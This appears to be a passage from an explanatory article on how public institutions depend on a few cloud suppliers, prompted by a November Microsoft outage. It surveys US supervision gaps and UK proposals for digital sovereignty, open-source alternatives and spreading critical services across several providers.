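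The US has no general system for supervising the suppliers that many public institutions depend on. Bank regulators can examine companies that provide services to banks, and one regulator asked lenders about the November outages, a source told The Straits Times. Federal security law applies to executive agencies, including the FBI, and FedRAMP checks the security of cloud services they buy. Congress and the federal courts run their own systems, while states and local governments make most decisions for their courts and police. A shared supplier can therefore have thousands of separate customers, none with the power to examine the risk to all of them.

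Courts and parliaments are left out partly to protect their independence. A minister who could give orders about a court's computers might use that power to pressure judges. Supervising the supplier would avoid much of this, because the regulator would tell Microsoft, not the court, what to fix.

### Proposals for digital sovereignty

The Microsoft outage strengthened calls for digital sovereignty, meaning more national control over the technology a country uses. MPs had already asked for a digital sovereignty strategy. Computer Weekly's *MPs call for UK government to back sovereign IT* (2026) reports that an amendment proposed in June would require an assessment of the risks of overseas technology in critical infrastructure.

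After the outage, the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, stressed what it calls operational resilience, the ability to keep critical systems working if access, terms or suppliers change. Less than £1 in every £6 that the public sector spends with its biggest technology suppliers goes to British companies. Roa Powell, an IPPR researcher, told Breese that Britain did not yet have good enough alternatives for everything. She pointed to France, which has built La Suite, an open-source set of office programs for its public servants. IPPR had already argued in August for using competition powers against dominant technology companies, in *Big tech market power holds us back* (2026).

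Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science and Technology Committee, said in a committee statement on 13 November that the outage again exposed Britain's dependence on a few American suppliers. She made no new proposal, but the committee's June report had called for a "period of over-correction". This would include making departments reopen contracts to competition and use open-source standards, according to Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip*. Regular competition makes it easier to leave a supplier, but departments could still all choose the same new one.

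In *Microsoft outage shows big tech can't be 'too big to fail'* (2026), published in the Australian Computer Society's magazine, Information Age, Andrew Cullen similarly argues that renting software moved power from customers to suppliers. He was not stating the Society's policy. A customer who bought a program outright could keep the old version, whereas one who rents it depends on the supplier every day. This explains well why the November outage stopped so many offices, but owned software also needs patches and someone to run it.

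The British government agrees with part of the criticism. Ian Murray, the minister who answered for the government on 16 November, said that relying on a few suppliers "can create risks to resilience, competition and value for money". He pointed to £500 million for a sovereign AI fund, £1 billion for AI hardware and £2 billion for quantum technology, and said the government wanted both the best technology and more British capability. None of those sums is mainly for email or ordinary cloud services, which failed in the recent outages. Powell similarly said the strategy had focused on AI and neglected the cloud.

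National suppliers would reduce the risk that a foreign government orders a service cut off. At present, switching to another large cloud company offers little protection against such an order. According to the House of Lords Library, three American companies held almost two thirds of the world market in 2025, and the only non-American companies in the top eight were Chinese. But a British supplier that served every court, hospital and ministry would be as much a common cause of failure as Microsoft is now, and the Daejeon fire showed how badly a nationally owned system can fail.

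The Open Rights Group's *Tech Giants and Giant Slayers* calls shared open technology the most effective route to sovereignty. No company can withdraw open-source software, because anyone may copy it, and another supplier can maintain it if the first one leaves. But a flaw in PHP, which is open source, still led the British government to take 32 services offline.

The proposal that most directly addresses simultaneous failure comes from Taylor Gese of the Future of Technology Institute, a European think tank. Gese told Breese that leaving Microsoft and Amazon at once would be impossible, but that critical services should be spread over at least a couple more cloud providers. The government would first have to find out which services already share a provider, then divide them so that a hospital does not fail at the same time as the neighbouring hospital that takes its patients.
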